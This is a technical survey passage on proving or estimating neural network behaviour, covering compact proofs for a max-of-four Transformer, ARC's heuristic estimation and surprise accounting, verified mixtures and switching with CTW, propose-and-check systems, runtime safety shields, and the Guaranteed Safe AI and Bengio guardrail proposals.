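Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on a network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The network is a Transformer with one attention layer and, going by the sizes they give, 8,320 weights. They trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, and the average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92%.

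They analyzed one of the networks and found that it uses a simple method. The attention layer divides its attention among the four numbers, giving each about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number one smaller. The layer then raises each number's score in proportion to its share of attention, and the network outputs the number with the highest score. The layer gives 50 almost all its attention when the numbers are 17, 50, 3 and 31, but only about 53% when they are 49, 50, 49 and 49. Neither the order of the numbers nor the direct path that carries the last number to the output without passing through attention has much effect.

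Each proof by Gross and colleagues combines a mathematical argument that a certain program never returns a figure above a network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are, with a run of that program on one network's weights. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Because the argument holds for all weights, a mistaken explanation of the network can make the bound low but not false. They could therefore use the same programs on all 151 networks after closely studying just one.

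### What each proof costs and certifies

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers. With ten numbers, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs.

Another proof takes much less computation because it uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. The right answer's lead over any given wrong answer, multiplied by a positive number, is a sum with one term for each number in the input. If order is ignored, the sum for 9, 20, 50, 31 is the average of the sums for 9, 9, 50, 31 and 20, 20, 50, 31. So if the network gets both of those inputs right, it must also get 9, 20, 50, 31 right. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Order does matter slightly, so the program assumes the worst order. The number of cases grows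 with the cube of the range of numbers, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

To run in less than cubic time, the program can't check every combination of three numbers. It groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst member. It also assumes the worst contribution from the direct path, without checking which contribution goes with which input. This matters in close cases such as 49, 50, 49, 49, where, with typical values for these networks, 50 leads 49 by only about 1.5, while entries in the direct path are about 2.5 in size. In practice the direct path rarely changes the answer, but this proof can't rely on that.

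Further versions simplify the network's internal tables. One table, with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, lists how strongly each possible last number directs attention to each number. Each entry is close to the product of one value for its row and one for its column, so 128 values nearly determine the table. The program uses the simplified table and a worst-case limit on the error. The figures below are averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to a power of two.

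| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, attention table and direct path both simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest limits on the errors | 2 million | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is a good tradeoff, reducing computation by a factor of four million while lowering the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lower the bound far more. A network that always repeated its first number would be right about 26% of the time, so the last bound is nearly useless. The sub-cubic proofs all take about the same amount of computation here, because the differences between them would only become large with a wider range of numbers or a larger network.

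Moving terms between parts of a score before bounding them recovers some of the loss. Suppose one part is y and another is −y, where y runs from 0 to 63. The total is always 0, but adding the lowest value of each part gives −63. Moving the second part's average for each y into the first part before taking the minimum gives the correct value of 0. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound drops from 70.2% to 34.9%. With a cruder limit on the error in the simplified direct path, the certified accuracy is about 0.0003%, or 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

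Gross and colleagues also found that the bounds depend on how well the explanation fits. Among proofs of the same type, the certified accuracy tended to be higher for networks whose attention table was closer to a simple product. For one type, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation. A bound can therefore be used to score an explanation, which is useful because interpretability researchers have few agreed ways to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one.

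For certifying accuracy, though, the held-out test described earlier gives a tighter bound than the cubic proof and requires no explanation of the network. With 10,000 random inputs, its margin is 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The proof's advantage is that it removes the 5% chance of being misled.

### Structureless errors

An explanation never accounts for every weight exactly. Gross and colleagues call the leftover part "structureless errors" when nobody can find a pattern in it. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the most harmful way.

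Suppose each unit in a layer receives 1,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and the explanation misses a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 on each input, with no visible pattern. In the worst case, every missed term has the same sign and the error is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the signs are unrelated, most terms cancel and the error is typically √1,000 × 0.01, or about 0.32. After two more sets of unexplained weights like these, the worst-case limit grows to 10³ = 1,000, while the typical error shrinks to 0.32³, or about 0.03. If the right answer leads by 5, an error of the typical size won't change the network's answer, but a proof based on the worst-case limit can't rule out a change.

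The worst case may also be impossible, because an input that makes all the terms agree in sign for one unit will usually make them cancel for the others. One can prove this by multiplying the three sets of weights together and checking the result, but a shorter proof is meant to avoid that work.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single attention table. The table is the product of several matrices, and they tried simplifying each matrix separately. Their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

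At least two later papers, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and by Jaburi and colleagues in 2025, worked on compact proofs. Wu and colleagues addressed a case in which two teams had studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and given seemingly valid explanations that contradicted each other, which shows why explanations need a strict test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, but say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models. GPT-2 small has about 15,000 times as many weights as the network that finds the largest number.

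### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, funded the work by Gross and colleagues. Drawing on that work, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, because it is so hard to prove that structure is absent. For instance, people expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be 0s because they know of no reason for any digit to be favoured, but nobody has proved it.

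ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning systematic. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call it a heuristic argument in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The basic rule is to assume two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, and then to revise the estimate.

An earlier example had two units, u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and v = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with x₁ and x₂ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each unit is positive half the time. If we presume the units are independent, we estimate that both are positive a quarter of the time. Once we notice that the input to v is minus the input to u, the estimate falls to 0, because they can never both be positive. A proof that used just the two separate frequencies could show only that the true fraction is between 0 and ½.

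In the calculation with 1,000 small errors, the same rule gives 0.32 instead of 10. The method is designed for this situation, where worst-case reasoning fails because nobody can prove that the errors' signs are unrelated.

ARC also proposes a way to score such arguments, called surprise accounting. Its example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, for the choice between OR and AND, and lowers the remaining surprise to 106 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also an exact negation of the top half. Describing that pattern brings the explanation to 23 bits and lowers the remaining surprise to zero, since either a statement or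 its negation is always true.

The last explanation is also a proof, but the one about the OR gate is not. Surprise accounting scores both on the same scale. It adds the bits needed to specify the explanation, which correspond to proof length, to the bits of surprise that remain, which correspond to tightness. However, the totals depend on a somewhat arbitrary starting point. For example, counting an OR gate as 1 bit assumes that OR and AND were the only options and equally likely.

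### An estimate for the largest-number network

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied the approach to a network of the same design that finds the largest of ten different numbers. He estimated its soft accuracy, which is the average probability the network assigns to the right answer, so his figures are not directly comparable with the certified accuracies above.

For each possible largest number, Wu's program estimates how much attention that number receives. It can compute the exact distribution of each attention score from the weights. But the share of attention also depends on the other nine scores, which the program treats as independent draws. They aren't quite independent, because the ten numbers all differ. The program assumes independence again when it adds up the terms in each output score. To keep the calculation small, it stores each distribution as ten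 values, the averages of its successive tenths. A run took about three seconds.

The estimate was 0.99992, against a measured value of 0.99990, but for a network this good, guessing 1 would also have been close. Wu's harder test used 100 networks made by adding random noise to every weight. On average, his estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high. Storing more than ten values per distribution consistently lowered the estimate, so the rounding also affects the result. An error of 2.5 points is small compared with the 25 or more that the sub-cubic proofs lose, but it is an overestimate, which a valid lower bound can never be.

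### Competing with random sampling

ARC has since adopted the practical standard of beating the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation. Its main result so far is for untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular network of this kind when its inputs follow a normal distribution. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of fully connected layers.) Sampling runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, with a squared error proportional to 1/N.

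Their method never runs the network. If a ReLU unit's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. A unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of many such outputs. If those outputs were independent, the sum would also be close to normal, and the program could repeat the calculation for each layer with a new mean and variance.

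The outputs are not independent, so the program also tracks cumulants, a series of quantities that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones measure how pairs of units vary together, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The user chooses the highest order, K. In a network of width n and fixed depth, the squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

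Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed depth and a strict enough accuracy target, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling as the width n grows. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU networks of width up to 256. At that width, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling, which ARC attributes to unoptimised code.

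Depth was also a problem in a public contest that ARC set up with AIcrowd. Contestants receive the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate the average activation of each unit within a fixed computing budget. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make methods based on cumulants more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which the switch divided by eight. The second phase closes on 17 October 2026.

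The method's advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each output was the probability that a unit's input exceeds 3. Estimating this probability from 5,695 samples is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. With a similar amount of computation, their method had a typical relative error under 30% even for probabilities of about two in a million, 100 times lower. ARC hopes eventually to train networks against estimates like these, to reduce the chance of a disaster that never occurs in the training data.

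### Trained networks

Training creates dependencies that the method assumes are absent. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result for random weights to the base case of a mathematical induction. The missing inductive step would update the estimate after each step of gradient descent, using some form of advice about which new dependencies matter. ARC expects this to be much harder. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train an 8-unit-wide network to imitate a random 16-unit-wide one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the smaller network's weights stopped being random during training.

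The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect the advice to be readable. Its *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided an algorithm can use it. ARC conjectures that, given a record of how training chose the weights, some such algorithm can always do at least as well as sampling. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold because it would make it possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. Even very small trained networks remain a challenge to explain, and ARC's *AlgZoo* collects unexplained ones with fewer than 1,500 weights.

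### What an estimate gives up

A heuristic estimate can be wrong by any amount, in either direction, even if every step of the calculation is correct. Suppose a network raises an alarm only when 20 units are all positive, and each is positive half the time. If we presume the units are independent, we estimate that the alarm sounds about once in a million inputs. But if all 20 units compute the same thing through different-looking weights, it sounds half the time. A proof that missed this connection could show only that the alarm sounds at most half the time, which is true. Testing the network on ten random inputs would almost certainly reveal the error in the estimate.

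Hoeffding's inequality also gives sampling a guarantee that holds for any fixed network, whatever its weights. The theorem of Wu and colleagues bounds the squared error averaged over random choices of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on a particular network. If someone deliberately hid a dependency in the weights, that average wouldn't apply to the resulting network. Wu and colleagues expect that handling such networks will require access to the process that chose the weights.

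It is also unclear when to stop looking for connections. ARC hopes for conclusions that hold up because the search for structure was thorough, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu found no existing formal framework for checking arguments of this kind. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) is one of the few attempts to build part of such a framework.

Wu and colleagues need an input distribution they can write down as a formula, and they list real data, which are available only as examples, as an open problem. A general inductive learner's sources are also not fixed in advance, so even a perfect estimate of its average loss on one source would leave its loss on the others unknown. An estimate could not replace the solver's result in the proof about the car in a crosswind either, because a single wrong estimate would break the induction.

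## Using an unverified network inside a verified learner

A system can have a proof that doesn't depend on what its network does. The network outputs suggestions, and ordinary code, which programmers can verify, determines how to use them. A good network makes the system perform well, but the proof holds even if the network is bad.

### Mixing the network with a proven predictor

One such design puts the network into a Bayesian mixture with a predictor that has a regret bound, such as CTW. If the two have equal prior weights, the mixture's total log loss on any sequence is at most one bit more than the better predictor's, by the mixture inequality.

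This removes much of the danger Li and Teng identified, that a network with a tiny average gap can do very badly in a rare environment. On the earlier three-leaf source, CTW's loss over a million symbols is at most about 36 bits more than necessary. The mixture's loss is therefore at most about 37 bits more than necessary, even if the network never saw such a source in training.

The trusted base now contains CTW and the code that combines the two predictions, but not the network. The combining code has to check the network's outputs, because a single undefined value could corrupt the mixture's weights and every later prediction. It can replace any invalid or late output with 1/2, which preserves the guarantee relative to CTW.

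Suppose a network trained on sequences of 256 symbols has lost 50 fewer bits than CTW after 256 symbols of a new sequence. It then starts to fail, as the Transformers tested on longer sequences did, and loses 3 bits per symbol while CTW loses 0.5.

| Symbols so far | Network's lead over CTW, in bits | Network's weight in the mixture | Mixture's total loss minus CTW's, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | almost 1 | −49 |
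| 266 | 25 | almost 1 | −24 |
| 276 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 286 | −25 | 0.00000003 | 1 |

The mixture keeps following the network until the network's lead over CTW is gone, which takes 20 symbols. Its total loss ends within one bit of CTW's, as the theorem guarantees. But after the network fails, the mixture loses 50 bits more than CTW on the same symbols.

### Letting the mixture switch

The best plan in this example would have been to follow the network for the first 256 symbols and CTW after that. A plain mixture can't match this. It averages the probabilities that the two predictors assign to the whole sequence, so its total loss is never lower than the better predictor's.

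van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call the delay the catch-up phenomenon. They predicted the characters of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with two Markov chains, one using the last character and the other using the last two. The simpler chain did better for about 100,000 characters and built up a lead of roughly 40,000 bits. A Bayesian mixture kept following it until about character 310,000, although the other chain had been predicting better for 210,000 characters.

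Their solution, the switch distribution, is a Bayesian mixture over schedules. Each schedule specifies which predictor to use first, when to change and which to use next. By the mixture inequality, following the best schedule costs at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that schedule's prior weight. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses a prior in which a switch at step t has probability 1/(t(t + 1)), so a switch at step 256 costs 16 bits. Suppose also that a schedule with m stretches has probability 2⁻ᵐ, and that each stretch is equally likely to use either predictor. The schedule that uses the network for 256 symbols and then CTW costs

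2 + 1 + 16 + 1 = 20 bits

That schedule beats CTW by 50 bits, so the switching mixture finishes at least 30 bits ahead of CTW, whereas the plain mixture finished 1 bit behind. The switching mixture also abandons the network after seven or eight bad symbols instead of 20, but its guarantee relative to either predictor alone weakens from one bit to two. The number of schedules is huge, but van Erven and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the number of symbols times the number of predictors.

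### Log loss does not measure harm

Even a switching mixture reacts only after some failures. Suppose a braking system relies on the plain mixture, and the network assigns a probability of 0.01 to an obstacle that is really there. This error adds 6.6 bits to the network's log loss. If the network has a 50-bit lead, perhaps from predicting the colour of the sky, it can make seven such errors before the mixture's total loss exceeds CTW's. The log-loss bound holds throughout, even though any one of these errors could cause a crash.

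Predictions that guide actions also affect which data the system sees. A car that never drives on ice gets no evidence about how well it predicts skids. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) says there is a well-known gap between accurate prediction under a system's usual behaviour and successful control.

### Proposing and checking

For some problems, finding an answer is hard but checking one is easy. An unverified network can then propose answers for a checker to accept or reject. If the checker is sound, every accepted answer is correct, and the network affects only how often and how quickly the system finds one.

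One example is model checking, which engineers use to prove that hardware or software never reaches a bad state. A model checker builds lemmas, each a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. A lemma with fewer conditions rules out more states, so the model checker tries deleting conditions one at a time, calling a logic solver each time to check whether the shorter lemma is still valid. These calls can take up most of the running time.

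Le, Si and Gurfinkel (2021), in *Data-driven Optimization of Inductive Generalization*, trained a network to guess which of a lemma's conditions to keep. If the solver confirms the guess, the model checker continues from the shortened lemma. Otherwise it goes back to the original lemma and proceeds as usual, so a bad guess wastes a solver call but can't introduce a false lemma. On a lemma with five conditions, the guided method made three solver calls instead of the usual five.

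On the harder test problems, the network's guess exactly matched the usual method's answer 72–77% of the time, and the model checker ran 25% faster. Across all the problems, however, the checker ran slower, because running the network and communicating with it took up almost half of the running time on average. Le and colleagues also tried to train a network to imitate the solver's check, without success.

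Gauthier and Urban (2025), in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, used a network to propose hypotheses for proofs by mathematical induction. They had 16,197 pairs of programs and wanted to prove that both programs in each pair compute the same sequence. For the triangular numbers 0, 1, 3, 6, 10…, one program adds up the numbers from 1 to x, and the other computes (x² + x)/2. If v(x) is the first program's output, a useful hypothesis is

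x² + x = 2v(x)

The equation holds at 0. Raising x by 1 increases both sides by 2(x + 1), so the equation holds for every x. The solver Z3 tries to complete each proof using the proposed hypotheses. A false hypothesis does no harm, because the rule of induction applies only if Z3 can prove both the starting case and the step.

They first trained the network on solutions to 2,506 problems, found using random hypotheses. They then had it propose hypotheses for every problem, added any new solutions to the training data and repeated the cycle. After about three months, the system had solved 5,565 problems. Three standard provers together solved 2,265 with up to a minute per problem, but provers supplied with hypotheses from simple hand-written rules solved 5,079. The network therefore improved on existing methods by less than the first comparison suggests, though it did solve 1,272 problems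 that the other methods couldn't. These results rely on the correctness of Z3, a much larger program than a proof assistant's kernel.

A proof assistant can also be the checker. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model, each on a problem open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that the accompanying Lean proofs contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. Readers still need to check that the formal statements match the original problems and that the proofs add no axioms. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

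OpenAI released another set of manuscripts in October 2026. Many have Lean proofs, but the rest need human referees. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes the company's attempts at ten other research problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

### Search with a bound on the effort

A sound checker doesn't guarantee that the search will find an answer. Levin tree search, which Laurent Orseau and colleagues published in 2018, also limits the search effort. It builds on a method for searching through programs that Leonid Levin described in 1973.

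The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one choice, such as the next step of a proof. The network assigns each choice a probability, and the product of these along a path is the path's probability, π. Let d be the number of nodes on the path, including the root. The algorithm always examines the unexamined node with the smallest d/π. It reaches a solution after examining at most d/π nodes, where d and π are the values for that solution.

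To see why, let C be the solution's value of d/π. Every node the search examines up to the solution has d/π of at most C, so the path to each endpoint of the examined tree contains at most Cπ nodes. The endpoints are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the whole tree has at most C nodes.

Since 1/π is 2 raised to the power of the log loss on the solution, each extra bit of loss doubles the limit. For example, if a proof needs 10 steps and each step has 20 choices, there are about 10¹³ possible sequences. If the network gives every correct step a probability of 1/2, the limit is 11 × 2¹⁰, or about 11,000 nodes. With a probability of 0.01 per correct step, the limit rises to about 10²¹ nodes, far more than trying every sequence would take.

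The one-bit guarantee helps here too. If the search follows an equal mixture of the network and a guide that treats all choices alike, the limit is at most twice what the better guide alone would give. That is about 23,000 nodes with the good network and about 2 × 10¹⁴ with the bad one. But nobody knows π for a solution before finding it, so we can't use the theorem to predict how long a particular search will take.

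### Overriding unsafe actions

A network that controls something has to act on time, and a safe action must be available at every step. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. A Simplex architecture hands control to a verified backup controller when continuing with the network would be unsafe. A shield leaves the network in control but rejects or changes individual unsafe actions.

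Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, built shields from small programs that imitate the network. One of their examples is a pendulum that a motor must keep upright. They first search for a simple formula whose actions resemble the network's while avoiding unsafe states. One such formula is

action = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity

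A solver then looks for a function E of the pendulum's state that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never rises when the formula is in control. If E exists, it follows by mathematical induction that the pendulum never reaches an unsafe state under the formula's control. If the solver can't find an E that covers all the starting states, the method looks for a formula that works from some of them, then adds more formulas until every starting state has one. Keeping the pendulum within 23° of upright took three formulas.

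When the system runs, the shield computes the state that the network's proposed action would lead to. If E is zero or negative there, the shield allows the action, whatever it is. Otherwise it uses the program's action instead, which the proof guarantees is safe.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven of them, the unshielded network never broke the safety rule. The table shows five of the other eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the system reached a steady state.

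| System | Safety failures without shield | Interventions by shield | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Eight-car convoy | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The shields prevented every failure. The shielded networks also settled faster than the verified programs alone, so the networks were worth keeping. Shielding usually added less than 10% to the running time, but it added 21% for the oscillator, where about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary.

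The proof assumes that the designer knows the equations of motion and a bound on any disturbances. It also simplifies the equations and treats time as a series of short steps. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole on the cart by 15 centimetres, they could build a new shield in about four minutes, much faster than retraining the network. But they had to know that the pole had changed. A general inductive learner often isn't given the rules its environment follows, so it would have to learn the model that the shield depends on, and the safety proof would be only as reliable as that model.

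Later designs are meant to do less work at runtime. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a verifier first finds the inputs for which the network's action is provably safe, and the shield checks actions only on the remaining inputs. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) replaces the network's actions in a fixed, finite set of regions, so the system needs no separate backup controller.

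In other systems, E is a neural network, which makes the proof harder. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks such a network only on the states the system could reach next. In a satellite rendezvous task, the monitor detected violations early enough to trigger a fail-safe response. This approach requires less verification beforehand, but the fail-safe response must still be known to be safe.

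A predictor can also have a simple override. One line of code can keep every probability between 0.05 and 0.95, which limits the loss on each bit even if the network is unverified. This protects against extreme confidence, but most wrong predictions are less extreme, and there is usually no way to recognise them before the next bit arrives.

### Extracting what the network learned

A more ambitious idea is to replace the network in the finished system with formally verified code. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes using powerful networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, then having AI systems turn these discoveries into such code. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger share of what they know as verified code.

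Tegmark reports results for what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes a specification and an AI system writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The success rate was 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs. On the easier task of proving existing code correct, the rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These results support the second half of the proposal but don't test the first, because the programs came from human-written specifications, not from the weights of a trained network.

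The pendulum program is a small example of extraction from a network. When Zhu and colleagues limited the strength of the motor, they couldn't train a safe linear formula directly, but they quickly got one by imitating a trained network. The network had learned something useful that they could then put into a provable form. But on most of their systems the extracted program performed worse than the shielded network, and on the cart it took almost three times as long to settle. We don't know how much performance a large language model would lose in such a translation.

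Extraction also needs a specification. For a pendulum, a list of the unsafe angles and speeds is enough. There is no specification for good text prediction, and that is as much of a problem for an extracted program as it was for the network.

### What a checker cannot confirm

A learner could also use propose and check to find explanations of data. The network would propose a program, and the checker would confirm that the program is short and reproduces the record. However, many programs can fit the same record and disagree about what comes next. For example, a short program that classifies n as prime exactly when n divides 2ⁿ − 2 is right for every n from 2 to 340, so a checker whose record ended at 340 would accept it. The program is wrong at 341, which is 11 × 31.

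Gauthier and Urban mention this danger in connection with their earlier work, in which a network found programs for more than 130,000 number sequences but the system tested each program on only finitely many terms. If one of two programs is known to be correct, a proof that they are equivalent shows that the other is correct too, but no such reference program exists for weather readings or English text.

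A checker can measure a program's length, but it generally can't prove that a long program is the shortest one that fits the record, because of Chaitin's theorem, mentioned earlier. Even the shortest program that fits the record may predict the future incorrectly.

Short explanations can still be more likely to be right. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested this with a benchmark of small artificial worlds. Each world has up to about a dozen objects, two properties that an object may have, and two relations that may link one object to another. Some objects are labelled, and a solver must find one logical formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world. For example, the hidden rule might be that an object is labelled exactly when every object it is linked to is itself linked to an object with property P. The solver can check any proposed formula exactly.

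In the main task, each of the 375 problems shows between four and ten worlds. Batzoglou took the formulas that passed the check and tested them on five new worlds per problem. He compared formulas at most one symbol longer than the hidden rule with longer ones. He also set a contrastive task with a second kind of world, in which the formula must not pick out exactly the labelled objects. The table shows how often accepted formulas from four of the models were exactly right on a new world. For the contrastive task, it counts only new worlds of the first kind.

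| Model | Main task, short formulas | Main task, longer formulas | Contrastive task, short formulas | Contrastive task, longer formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.6% | 56.9% | 14.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% | 12.1% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.8% | 20.6% | 11.0% | 4.7% |

Every formula in the table had been checked against the data it was given and fit all of it. Across the ten models in the full comparison, the short formulas in the main task were right on 77–98% of new worlds, and the longer ones on 7–73%.

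Batzoglou compared compact and bloated formulas for the same problem, in case longer formulas had done worse only because they came from harder problems. The comparison left out formulas that matched the hidden rule exactly. The compact formulas were right on 86.9% of new worlds, and the bloated ones on 12.5%. This is good evidence that length itself matters, at least for problems like these.

The contrastive task shows how much the data matter too. Its worlds were consistent with so many formulas that even the short ones were usually wrong on new worlds. The solver was still correct to accept them, because they met every condition in the problem.

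A compression bound can guarantee how well a short formula will do on new data, but it needs many examples. A formula of 20 symbols from an alphabet of 12 takes about 72 bits to describe. With ten i.i.d. worlds and 95% confidence, the margin is above 1, so the bound is vacuous. Lowering the margin to 0.1 would take about 2,600 worlds. The short formulas did much better than this bound could guarantee, partly because Batzoglou had built every problem around a short rule. With data from an unfamiliar source, a learner doesn't know whether a short rule exists.

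## Proposed systems and the dispute over them

The shield for the pendulum depended on known equations of motion and a short list of unsafe states. Several researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that run power grids, advise doctors or do scientific research, where nobody has a complete set of equations. Their proposals differ in where they put the neural network and what they would prove. Critics doubt that such proofs can establish much about the physical world.

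### Guaranteed Safe AI

The broadest proposal, from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what happens when the AI system acts. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

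Without a world model, a proof can only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. For the car in a crosswind, the world model consists of the rule for how the car moves and limits on how fast the wind changes and how large the sensor's error can be. The specification is that the car stays on the road, and the solver and proof assistant together are the verifier.

The main system can be any network, however opaque, because the verifier can check its individual outputs instead of its weights. Networks can also help build the other parts. A language model might write the world model as a program, or search for proofs. If it finds a proof, a small checker can confirm it. But no checker can confirm that a program matches the world, so a world model written by a network stays in the trusted base, even after experts have audited it.

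Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for world models starts with having no model, followed by a black-box simulator. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. At the top, no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. For strong guarantees, they want a verifier that can at least measure how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

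The guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

This is a position paper, and most of its examples are problems to solve, from translating computer code to building household robots. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has funded work towards the paper's approach through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop quantitative guarantees for particular sectors. One Oxford team planned to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps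 and batteries on the power grid, and its tasks included writing the safety specifications. These problems are much narrower than those a general learner faces, and engineers already have good models for some of them.

### Bengio's cautious scientist

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio proposes training a neural network to represent uncertainty about the world model itself. The network would estimate how plausible each hypothesis about the world is, given the data. The hypotheses could be programs, with prior weights like those in Solomonoff induction. Before acting, the system would search for a plausible hypothesis under which the action would cause serious harm, and reject the action if it found one.

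Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove bounds for an exact version of this idea. One of them doesn't need i.i.d. data, and its main step follows from the mixture's definition. Let μ be the true theory, w its prior weight and ξ the mixture. After data x, the weight of μ is

w × μ(x)/ξ(x)

When the true theory μ generates the data, the average of ξ(x)/μ(x) is at most 1. The probability that this ratio ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ, by a standard inequality. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of μ never falls below δw. In that case, a guardrail that uses the highest harm probability among all theories with at least that weight will not underestimate the true probability of harm, because μ is one of those theories.

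The drawback is extreme caution. If w is 2⁻²⁰ and δ is 0.01, the guardrail must take into account even theories with only about a hundred-millionth of the total weight, and any one of them can block a harmless action. The designer also has to know a lower limit on w, and w must not be zero.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten options with random rewards. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the run. There were 1,024 possible theories about the rewards, few enough to handle without a network. When the guardrail used even very implausible theories, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When it used only the leading theories, the agent often died. Intermediate settings did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the theories' harm predictions but lacks the first guardrail's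 guarantee.

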